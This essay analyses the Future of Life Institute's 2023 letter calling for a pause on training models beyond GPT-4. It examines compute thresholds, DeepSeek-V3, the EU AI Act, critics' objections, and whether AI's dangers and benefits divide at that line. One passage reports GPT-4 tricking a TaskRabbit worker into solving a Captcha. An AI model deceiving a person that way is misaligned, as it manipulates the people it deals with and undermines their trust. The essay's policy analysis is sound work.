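# How the 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter separated giant models from the rest of AI development

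## What the letter asked labs to stop and what it left free

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model and had been out for about a week. The institute added that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, so a few very large projects would stop while the rest of the field carried on. People have argued ever since about whether AI development can really be divided this way.

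The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation founded in 2014. It lobbies governments, funds research and campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. FLI's *Our mission* lists advanced AI, military AI and nuclear war among its present concerns. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs, according to *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

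The press covered the letter on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few early names were false, because the letter got onto social media before FLI was ready and some people maliciously added other people's names. FLI's page now gives a total of 31,810 signatures, though other counts differ, some by a lot.

No lab paused because of the letter. At the end of May, FLI complained in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Tegmark told Reed Albergotti in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. Musk said much the same in June, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,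 said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. But SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he said this to correct an earlier version of the letter, so it hardly counts as compliance.

### Compute, general-purpose AI and narrow AI

A model such as GPT-4 gets its abilities from training, in which computers process an enormous quantity of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

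OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), FLI's policy brief of 12 April, included an estimate that it was about eight times the compute used for the next largest model and about seventy times that used for GPT-3, released in 2020. Training on that scale took thousands of specialised chips running for months, so very few companies could attempt it.

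A general-purpose AI system can do, or be adapted to do, many distinct tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. GPT-4 drafts letters, writes code and answers exam questions. A narrow AI system does a fixed and limited job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives self-driving cars as an example, and software that predicts protein structures is another.

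Size and generality are separate because a general-purpose model can be small, and a company could in principle use a great deal of compute to train a narrow one. FLI used neither "general-purpose" nor "narrow" in the letter. "Giant" appears only in the title, where it roughly means at or beyond the largest scale of models at the time.

### The wording of the letter

FLI asked "all AI labs" for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

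FLI wanted labs to stop training models. They could still run finished models, sell them, or build products on them, so a company with GPT-4 already on its servers could keep using it.

The pause was to last at least six months, but its full length was unclear. In its April brief, FLI described the request as a pause "until" the labs had their safety protocols in place, so if the protocols were unfinished after six months, the labs would presumably have had to keep waiting.

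The exemption comes at the end of the paragraph about protocols. FLI wrote that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", but a retreat from a dangerous race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". This description combines size with two technical properties. A black-box model is one whose developers can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the steps between. An emergent capability is an ability that appears in larger models and that nobody predicted from smaller ones, which is much of why the models are unpredictable.

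Size is the only one of these properties that a lab can know before it starts a training run. The others also don't separate GPT-4 from its successors. GPT-4 was a black box, as were much smaller models, and FLI was content for people to go on using all of them. So in practice the exemption has to depend on scale. Another passage of the letter supports this reading. FLI quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of the compute behind new models, and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

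In the next sentence, FLI called for AI research and development to be "refocused" on making the best existing systems more "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the exemption because it covers AI research in general. A team working on weather forecasts would not have to pause, but it might have to change its subject. FLI almost certainly had in mind the people who would otherwise be building the next giant model, although it didn't specify them.

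Put together, the request comes to this:

- Paused, for at least six months: training any system more powerful than GPT-4, at any lab.
- Redirected: research effort, towards making today's strongest systems safer and more accurate, and towards common safety protocols.
- Untouched: training systems at or below GPT-4's level, using and selling the models that already existed (GPT-4 included), and work on narrow AI.

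The last item is partly inference, because FLI did not name specific activities that could continue. On that point, FLI offered only the general statement and a hope that society would enjoy an "AI summer" and "reap the rewards" of the systems it already had.

### The FAQ and the policy brief

FLI's FAQ said the letter did not imply a pause or ban on all AI research and development, or on the use of systems already on the market. The request concerned "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". The pause covered only frontier training runs by the largest developers, so everyone else could keep training. FLI did not expect this to let other countries catch up, because it thought six months was too short for anyone to do so.

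The precedents FLI chose were also restrictions on particular kinds of research that let the rest of biology continue. Its FAQ cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists prohibited certain experiments with recombinant DNA and wrote rules for conducting the rest. A footnote to the letter mentions human cloning and gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous.

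The FAQ also changed the description of what to pause from systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 to models "larger" than GPT-4. SiliconANGLE reported Altman's complaint that the letter lacked "most technical nuance" about where to pause. FLI responded to such questions by saying that training compute is a good proxy for power. Relying on the FAQ is also difficult because FLI said at the top that it did not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories, who had signed the letter and not the FAQ, which came out nine days after the letter's date.

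FLI's policy brief described the pause even more narrowly, as applying to "the riskiest and most resource-intensive AI experiments", those meant to increase the size and general capabilities of the most powerful systems yet built. The rest of the brief covers far more than these experiments. FLI wanted independent auditors to certify a model before release if it was general-purpose, its training used large amounts of compute, or its intended use was likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing.

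FLI's example of an obvious risk is a credit-scoring system that discriminates against certain ethnic groups. Such a system is narrow and can be far smaller than GPT-4, so the pause would not delay its developer. The developer would still need a certificate from an outside auditor and would probably face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. FLI proposed strict liability for general-purpose systems and for any system likely to serve a function that could materially affect people's rights or wellbeing.

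Some of the measures depended on size. Governments would require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of specialised compute. FLI also wanted national agencies to require records of AI safety incidents regardless of a system's size, such as when facial recognition leads police to arrest an innocent person. It endorsed a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek under which an agency could decide which systems to oversee based on either the amount of compute or the number of people affected.

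The letter therefore exempted smaller systems from the pause but not from regulation. FLI held this position before April. The letter already lists liability for harm and a system of audits and certification among the things developers and policymakers should build "in parallel", and FLI set no minimum system size for either. In the FAQ, it acknowledged that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

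### How signatories and others understood it

The more common misreading made the letter's request broader than it was. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research" on AI for six months. New Lines Magazine wrote of "an immediate halt to AI development". Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) represented the request accurately on 30 March, quoting both the reference to GPT-4 and the "stepping back" wording.

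Russell, who had advised on the drafting and signed the letter, objected to the broad reading in the World Economic Forum video *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*. "Some people say it bans AI research and so on," he said. By his account, it asked for a pause on "the development and release of still more powerful models" so that regulation could catch up. That is much closer to the text, although FLI's request was to stop training and did not mention release. Tegmark was still making the same correction in September, saying "We didn't call for a pause on everything."

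FLI is partly to blame for the confusion. In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* sent out the same day as the FAQ, Akhil (2023) opened the item on the letter by calling on labs to "temporarily pause training powerful models!" The comparison with GPT-4 comes only further down. A subscriber who read only the first line would have thought the letter demanded much more than it did.

It is harder to establish what the signatories thought they were signing. The best evidence is *Why They're Worried*, for which two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signatories in person. The respondents chose to answer, and the students admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", so the study's percentages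 can't be applied to the other thirty thousand signatories. The students also asked mainly about motives and worries, not about the exemption.

It is still good evidence that signing the letter did not mean agreeing with its text. Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed anyway, mostly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

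Some participants wanted to stop more AI development than FLI did, and others less. The software researcher James Koppel thought systems more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop, with or without a six-month wait. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise the data and training methods. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, favoured strong rules for industry so long as they did not inhibit research. That would separate companies from research laboratories, a different boundary from FLI's. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, came nearest to the letter's approach. He thought it might still be possible to say that no model "bigger than 'X'" should train on certain domains, but did not specify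 X.

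## Where "more powerful than GPT-4" draws the line

FLI set its threshold by naming a product, GPT-4, rather than a measurement. A model can exceed GPT-4 in size but not in capability, or the reverse, so a lab that wanted to obey the letter had to decide which comparison counted. FLI offered power, size, opacity, unpredictability and emergent capabilities as possible criteria.

### Size, capability and opacity

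A model's size can mean its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the amount of data it learns from, or its training compute, which rises with both. Its capability is what it can do. Size and capability usually rise together when a company builds a bigger version of the same design, but they are much less closely related across models of different designs or years.

A neural network's opacity has little to do with its size or the range of tasks it can do. Researchers have worked out how some toy networks operate, but almost any network big enough to be useful is a black box. Nobody can follow the steps inside it because training sets its parameters automatically, without anyone choosing them for a reason. A network that only plays chess or only transcribes speech is opaque for the same reason as GPT-4, though it may be thousands of times smaller.

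A model's unpredictability depends partly on its size. Developers can forecast quite well how far a model's average error will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills the model will gain. Even so, an emergent capability doesn't appear at one fixed size, since better data or a better training method can produce it in a smaller model. A company could also build a model larger than GPT-4 that had no unexpected capabilities.

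### Training compute as a proxy for power

FLI's FAQ changed "more powerful" to "larger", replacing a test of capability with one of size. FLI connected the two through training compute, a proxy it said most researchers "currently" accepted. It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but did not propose a number.

Compute is attractive as a measure mainly because a lab has to arrange the chips for a run in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will need, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In its policy brief, FLI added that compute is fairly easy to measure and largely correlates with a general-purpose system's capabilities and the size of its risks. The supply chain for advanced chips is also highly centralised, so governments can apply pressure there, while talent, data and algorithms are much harder to monitor.

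FLI took the brief's figure for GPT-4's compute from Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models. Google's Minerva came second, with about an eighth as much. Epoch AI now estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the chips OpenAI is thought to have used and how long they ran.

Epoch labels this estimate "low-precision", and it may be a little low. The start-up Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute for its model Inflection-2.5. On Epoch's estimate, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than Inflection had reported for an earlier, weaker model.

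In March 2023 this imprecision hardly mattered. No known model fell between Minerva and GPT-4, so a threshold anywhere in that eightfold gap would have separated the same models. The gap has since filled up. By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers, and another 22 that were probably below that level but might not be. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often has to infer compute from a model's test scores. For models whose true compute is known, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put many current models on the wrong side of a line at GPT-4.

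### Stronger models with less compute

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion of them are active for any one token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at each step. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, two for making a prediction and four for working out how to correct it:

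6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. It excludes the later stages of training, which took only about 4% of the chip time. DeepSeek still found the finished model comparable to GPT-4o, OpenAI's stronger successor to GPT-4, on a range of standard tests.

The proxy does even worse when DeepSeek's model is compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek tested the basic versions of both models under the same conditions, and its model scored higher on most tests. It scored 64.4 against Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, and 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Yet Epoch estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times DeepSeek's figure. A compute threshold at GPT-4's level would therefore have stopped Meta from training the weaker model but allowed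 DeepSeek to train the stronger one.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 |

OpenAI's own small models raise the same difficulty. Its o3-mini and o4-mini, both from 2025, are far better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Because they are small, Epoch thinks both probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

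However, developers often train small models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, so a long pause on giant models would probably have slowed some small ones too. Labs could still have distilled GPT-4 and any other existing model under the letter's terms.

These models are part of a general trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) searches a large set of models for cases where a later model matches an earlier one's capabilities with less compute, and uses them to check its estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the threefold rate, after three years a lab can match GPT-4 with a twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

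Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the biggest improvements pay off mainly at large scale. Companies at the frontier have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while for builders of small models, algorithms have improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware. If that is right, models trained with less compute than GPT-4 will take longer to match it than the headline rates of progress suggest, although DeepSeek-V3 did so within two years.

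### GPT-4 with additions

A company can also make a model more useful or more dangerous without a new giant training run. SiliconANGLE reported that at an MIT event in April 2023, Altman complained that the letter ignored safety issues raised by OpenAI "doing other things on top of GPT-4". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) suggests he probably meant plugins, which OpenAI had announced in March. Plugins let GPT-4 access the internet, run code and take actions for users.

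OpenAI could add plugins without training anything, so the pause did not cover them on any reading. It is less clear whether it covered post-training. If OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 until it was clearly more capable, it would be training a system "more powerful than GPT-4", which the pause covered by the letter's wording. But the model would be no larger, so by the FAQ's wording OpenAI could continue. FLI had also asked labs to make the best existing systems more accurate and robust, and a more accurate GPT-4 would be more powerful in any ordinary sense.

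Counting compute doesn't settle this, because post-training can use so little of it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute in the original training run. Post-training for DeepSeek-V3 took 5,000 of 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%, yet DeepSeek says it notably improved the model's reasoning.

Since late 2024, labs have also sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch believes OpenAI built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It does not infer their training compute from test scores, because part of their performance comes from the extra compute they use while answering. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that reasons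 for longer or tries many answers. *Beyond Training* also finds that none of the existing legal thresholds it reviews counts compute used after training.

### Large models for a single task

FLI almost certainly did not mean to pause narrow models, such as weather models, but a rule based on compute alone would pause any that took as much compute to train as GPT-4.

The EU faces this problem because its AI Act puts special duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provisionally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", so the facts about a particular model can override the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe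 speech meets the provisional test because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The Commission also excludes chess and weather models trained with the same amount of compute, if they are limited to those tasks.

These examples are too small to test FLI's line, since 10^24 FLOP is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Epoch looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. The closest cases are video generators. Epoch suspects that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 passed 10^25 FLOP, although it calls this speculative. None of them can do most of what GPT-4 does, and it is hard to say what would make a video generator "more powerful" than a language model. A rule based only on compute and set at GPT-4's level would therefore have caught very few narrow systems, if any. FLI could leave narrow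 AI undefined because nobody was building it at that scale.

### Objections and replies

Soon after the letter, John Villasenor set out the drafting problems in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*. He objected that a moratorium would delay benefits, and he asked what size would count as too large, which metric would define it, who would measure it, and whether anyone could write the rule without leaving easy loopholes. He also asked whether a moratorium would cover related technologies that could make it possible to build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

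His questions about the number and the metric have turned out to be answerable. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines include two methods for estimating a model's training compute. One starts from the hardware, as Epoch did for GPT-4, and the other from the model's architecture, as in the DeepSeek-V3 calculation above. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, has since proposed compute caps with his own counting rules. FLI could have made the letter clearer by naming a figure in 2023.

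Villasenor also thought that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are "readily accessible". This argument was weak for GPT-4 in 2023, because a training run on that scale needed thousands of specialised chips for months, but it gets stronger as the compute requirement falls. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, and compute-based rules would probably stop being feasible.

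The loopholes are a more serious problem, and they are much of what Altman was objecting to when he said the letter lacked "technical nuance". At the same MIT event, he predicted that the era of "these giant models" was ending and that developers would "make them better in other ways". Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, explains that Altman wanted the industry to focus on capability rather than parameter counts. Altman ran the company with the most to lose from a pause, but he was right that developers would find other ways to improve models, though wrong that giant runs were over. xAI trained Grok-3 with about 22 times GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI projected about thirty notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. OpenAI itself used less compute to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected it to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

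FLI could reply that it never needed compute to track capability exactly. In its policy brief, it accepted that better chips and algorithms would make training cheaper, but expected that only the richest developers would be able to afford the most powerful systems of any period. That prediction has been fairly accurate. Compute shows reasonably well which labs are near the frontier in a given year, and a six-month pause needed little more than that. After a few years, though, compute is a poor guide to which models exceed a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's.

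Some people who favour a global pause have worried that a ban on large runs alone would be dangerous to lift. During the ban, researchers would keep improving algorithms and post-training, and companies would keep buying chips. When it ended, labs could use the better methods and extra chips all at once, perhaps in a fiercer race than before. At the rates in *The Closing Window*, six months of algorithmic progress would let a lab get between 1.7 and 8 times as much from the same chips. The build-up of hardware could matter more in a long pause. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

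*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a partial answer. If researchers need large runs to discover many of the improvements as well as to benefit from them, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and less of it would accumulate. Companies could still stockpile chips, though, unless governments restricted those as well.

A common remedy for falling compute requirements is to lower the threshold over time. *The Closing Window* says that regulators must do this if labs become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below the existing threshold. But each reduction exempts fewer models. If regulators had started at GPT-4's compute in 2023 and cut the limit threefold each year, it would now be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than the training compute of the chess, weather and transcription models in the Commission's examples. A rule based on compute alone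 would then stop some narrow AI, and FLI would need the definition it could do without in 2023.

The other remedy is to use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The EU's 10^25 threshold works roughly like this. The developer of a model above it has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but can keep training and can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

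Experts give modest support to using training compute to identify AI systems for further scrutiny. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). This use of compute averaged 0.68, although respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against it. Respondents agreed more strongly, with an average of 1.20, that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks. The statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute averaged 0.28, and opinions varied more on it than on any other statement.

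The respondents came from expert networks, so they don't represent the whole field. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that asking about thresholds in such detail may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Even so, the results favour the EU's approach over the one in FLI's FAQ, which suggested that crossing a compute threshold could be enough to stop a training run, without a second test of whether the system was dangerous or even general-purpose.

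## Whether the dangers and the benefits of AI divide at that line

A line at GPT-4, however roughly drawn, is only useful if something important changes there. FLI never set out a full argument that it does, but the exemption depends on three claims:

1. The dangers that justify a pause come from models beyond GPT-4.
2. People can get the benefits they want from AI without such models.
3. A pause on such models would stay within its stated limits.

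### Dangers from existing systems

In the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked four questions about what society should allow. Two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control of civilisation, and GPT-4 could not cause either. The other two were about propaganda and automating jobs. FLI put both in extreme terms, asking whether machines should "flood" information channels and automate "all the jobs", and that might require models stronger than GPT-4. But GPT-4 could already write propaganda and do parts of many jobs, and the letter's terms allowed people to keep using it for both.

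The examples in the Future of Life Institute's FAQ fit the exemption even less well. FLI gave three warnings to readers who doubted human-level AI was coming. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons. GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a test meant to keep bots out. A person had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. All three involved systems that already existed. The drug-design model was also narrow AI, so FLI would have let its developers continue.

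David Manheim, a researcher who favours an eventual international moratorium, later cited the same drug-design model as a sign of danger. A reader objected that a pause on frontier language models would not have affected that model. Manheim answered that governments need to track compute for both kinds of model, though a drug-design model may be far too small for such tracking to detect.

The first footnote in FLI's letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter. On 31 March, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which says that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The harms they named, quoted in PC Gamer's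 *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, were the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. None of these harms begins at a particular model size. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

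They still thought size mattered, however. Fortune quoted Bender as saying that the 2021 paper had warned against a "head-long rush to ever larger language models", though the harms had never been about "too powerful A.I." The harms she lists in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* include environmental damage from heavy energy use. Larger models generally take more energy and data to train, so FLI's pause would have slowed the growth of some of the harms she described but done nothing about the others.

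Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, the effect on workers and safety were three of the main risks, but thought FLI had picked the speculative version of each. They worried less about propagandists than about people trusting a model's confident mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On labour, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT. On safety, they warned that hackers could make AI assistants leak personal data or shut systems down, and that existing models were already vulnerable.

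Kapoor and Narayanan therefore preferred product safety and consumer protection rules, which could differ between a search engine and a medical assistant. They still take a similar approach. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they want governments to guard against specific threats, for instance by regulating the laboratories that synthesise viruses, instead of limiting what models can do. They were too dismissive of how capable larger models would become, and called the prospect of human-level AI a fever dream. But their point about security doesn't depend on how capable models become, since even a weak assistant can leak a hospital's records.

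FLI replied in the FAQ that present harms "merit work to solve" and that the two sets of concerns were "not mutually exclusive". It could point to its support for the EU's AI Act and to the audits and liability it wanted for smaller systems. This is a reasonable answer, but with it FLI gives up the claim that the important dangers all lie beyond GPT-4. A pause now deals with the dangers of larger models, and ordinary regulation deals with everything else. Propaganda and job losses then do little to justify the pause, so the case for it rests almost entirely on the risk of losing control.

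### Why stop scaling in particular

Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked the signatories why scaling needed special treatment. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety but wrote only for himself. He asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press or the internet, why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He also questioned signatories who had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he asked, then GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, so why not scale up as fast as possible?

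The argument about stupidity is weak because people will trust a more capable model with more important work, where its remaining mistakes can do more damage. It also doesn't address FLI's concern that AI was becoming "human-competitive". The comparison with the printing press is harder to answer for anyone mainly worried about misinformation or jobs, because earlier technologies also spread misinformation and disrupted jobs.

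Aaronson found Eliezer Yudkowsky more consistent than most of the signatories. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years. On Aaronson's account, Yudkowsky can answer all four questions: AI differs from other technologies because it could become to us what we are to orangutans; six months is far too short but better than nothing; scaling will be safe once researchers can explain mathematically why their systems won't do anything bad; and GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive. Aaronson did not accept Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the story leading from GPT-5 to human extinction still had "a few too many gaps" for him.

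Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on 29 March that he had refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted to stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with a ceiling on compute that would come down as algorithms improved. He was also drawing a line by scale, since the ceiling would still have allowed smaller training runs, even though he ended with "Shut it all down".

If he had complete freedom to write the law, he "might" make a single exception for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Its developers would have to keep internet text out of the training data and stop training before the system began talking or planning. He would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all. His addenda of 30 and 31 March are about the use of force and the risk of nuclear war, and don't change this position.

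These conditions concern what a model learns and what it can do, not its size. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* later explained a similar idea. Training on programming, AI research or human psychology would probably make a model dangerous sooner than training on medicine. Developers could therefore have a weak AI reduce medical papers to bare facts, from which a second AI could learn medicine without learning about people or computers. MIRI thinks such a system might possibly find cures for cancer before it showed any warning signs.

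But MIRI expects this to work only up to a point. General intelligence helps solve some medical problems, so an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually become more intelligent in general. MIRI would prefer that nobody try. If MIRI is right, a narrow model is safer than a general one of the same size, but above some scale, governments should restrict narrow models too.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, gave a more practical reason for singling out scale. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI research was too varied and too widely spread for anyone to slow all of it by decree, but that it might make sense to slow the training of much larger language models. Researchers could use the time for alignment work, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, on models that had only recently become capable enough to study usefully. This defence requires only that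 the worst dangers lie beyond GPT-4 and that large training runs are easier to stop than other research.

Piper thought the dangerous point lay beyond GPT-4. In her view, the most important pause would come later, before labs trained a model powerful enough to make humans obsolete, and an immediate pause was mostly valuable as preparation. She also thought the exemption could backfire. OpenAI might be the only lab able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so its rivals could spend the pause training models of GPT-4's size, and OpenAI might then respond with an even bigger run than it had planned. Rivals took most of a year to match GPT-4, which suggests that FLI was right to think six months was too short for them to catch up, though a longer pause would have given them time.

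### Benefits with and without larger models

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed the letter online with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Ng said that people were finding valuable uses for AI in education, healthcare and coaching, and that a better model than GPT-4 would help with all of them. Villasenor made a similar objection for Brookings, listing drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling, weather forecasting and education among the fields that AI would benefit. Much of the work on his list suits specialised systems, which FLI did not ask anyone to stop building. His objection is stronger for education and legal services, where he had large language models in mind.

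Weather forecasting supports FLI's position. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin. One storm proves little, but *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

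Weather models are tiny beside GPT-4. GraphCast, an earlier one from DeepMind, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's chips, each capable of at most 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second:

32 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 2.4 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is the most GraphCast could have used, about a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. The hurricane model is newer and may have used more, but almost certainly not a thousand times more.

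Medicine has specialised systems too, such as Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025. It learned from DNA sequences much as GPT-4 learned from text. It can predict whether mutations in a breast cancer gene are likely to be harmful and design genomes as long as those of bacteria. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Dangers also exist below the line. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data because a model that designs genomes might help someone design a pathogen.

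General models also have medical uses. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reported on AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits and warns of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards.

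AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. Read literally, the letter would have stopped OpenAI from training that model during the pause. But the tool did not need a model larger than GPT-4, since DeepSeek-V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and took less compute to train than GPT-4.

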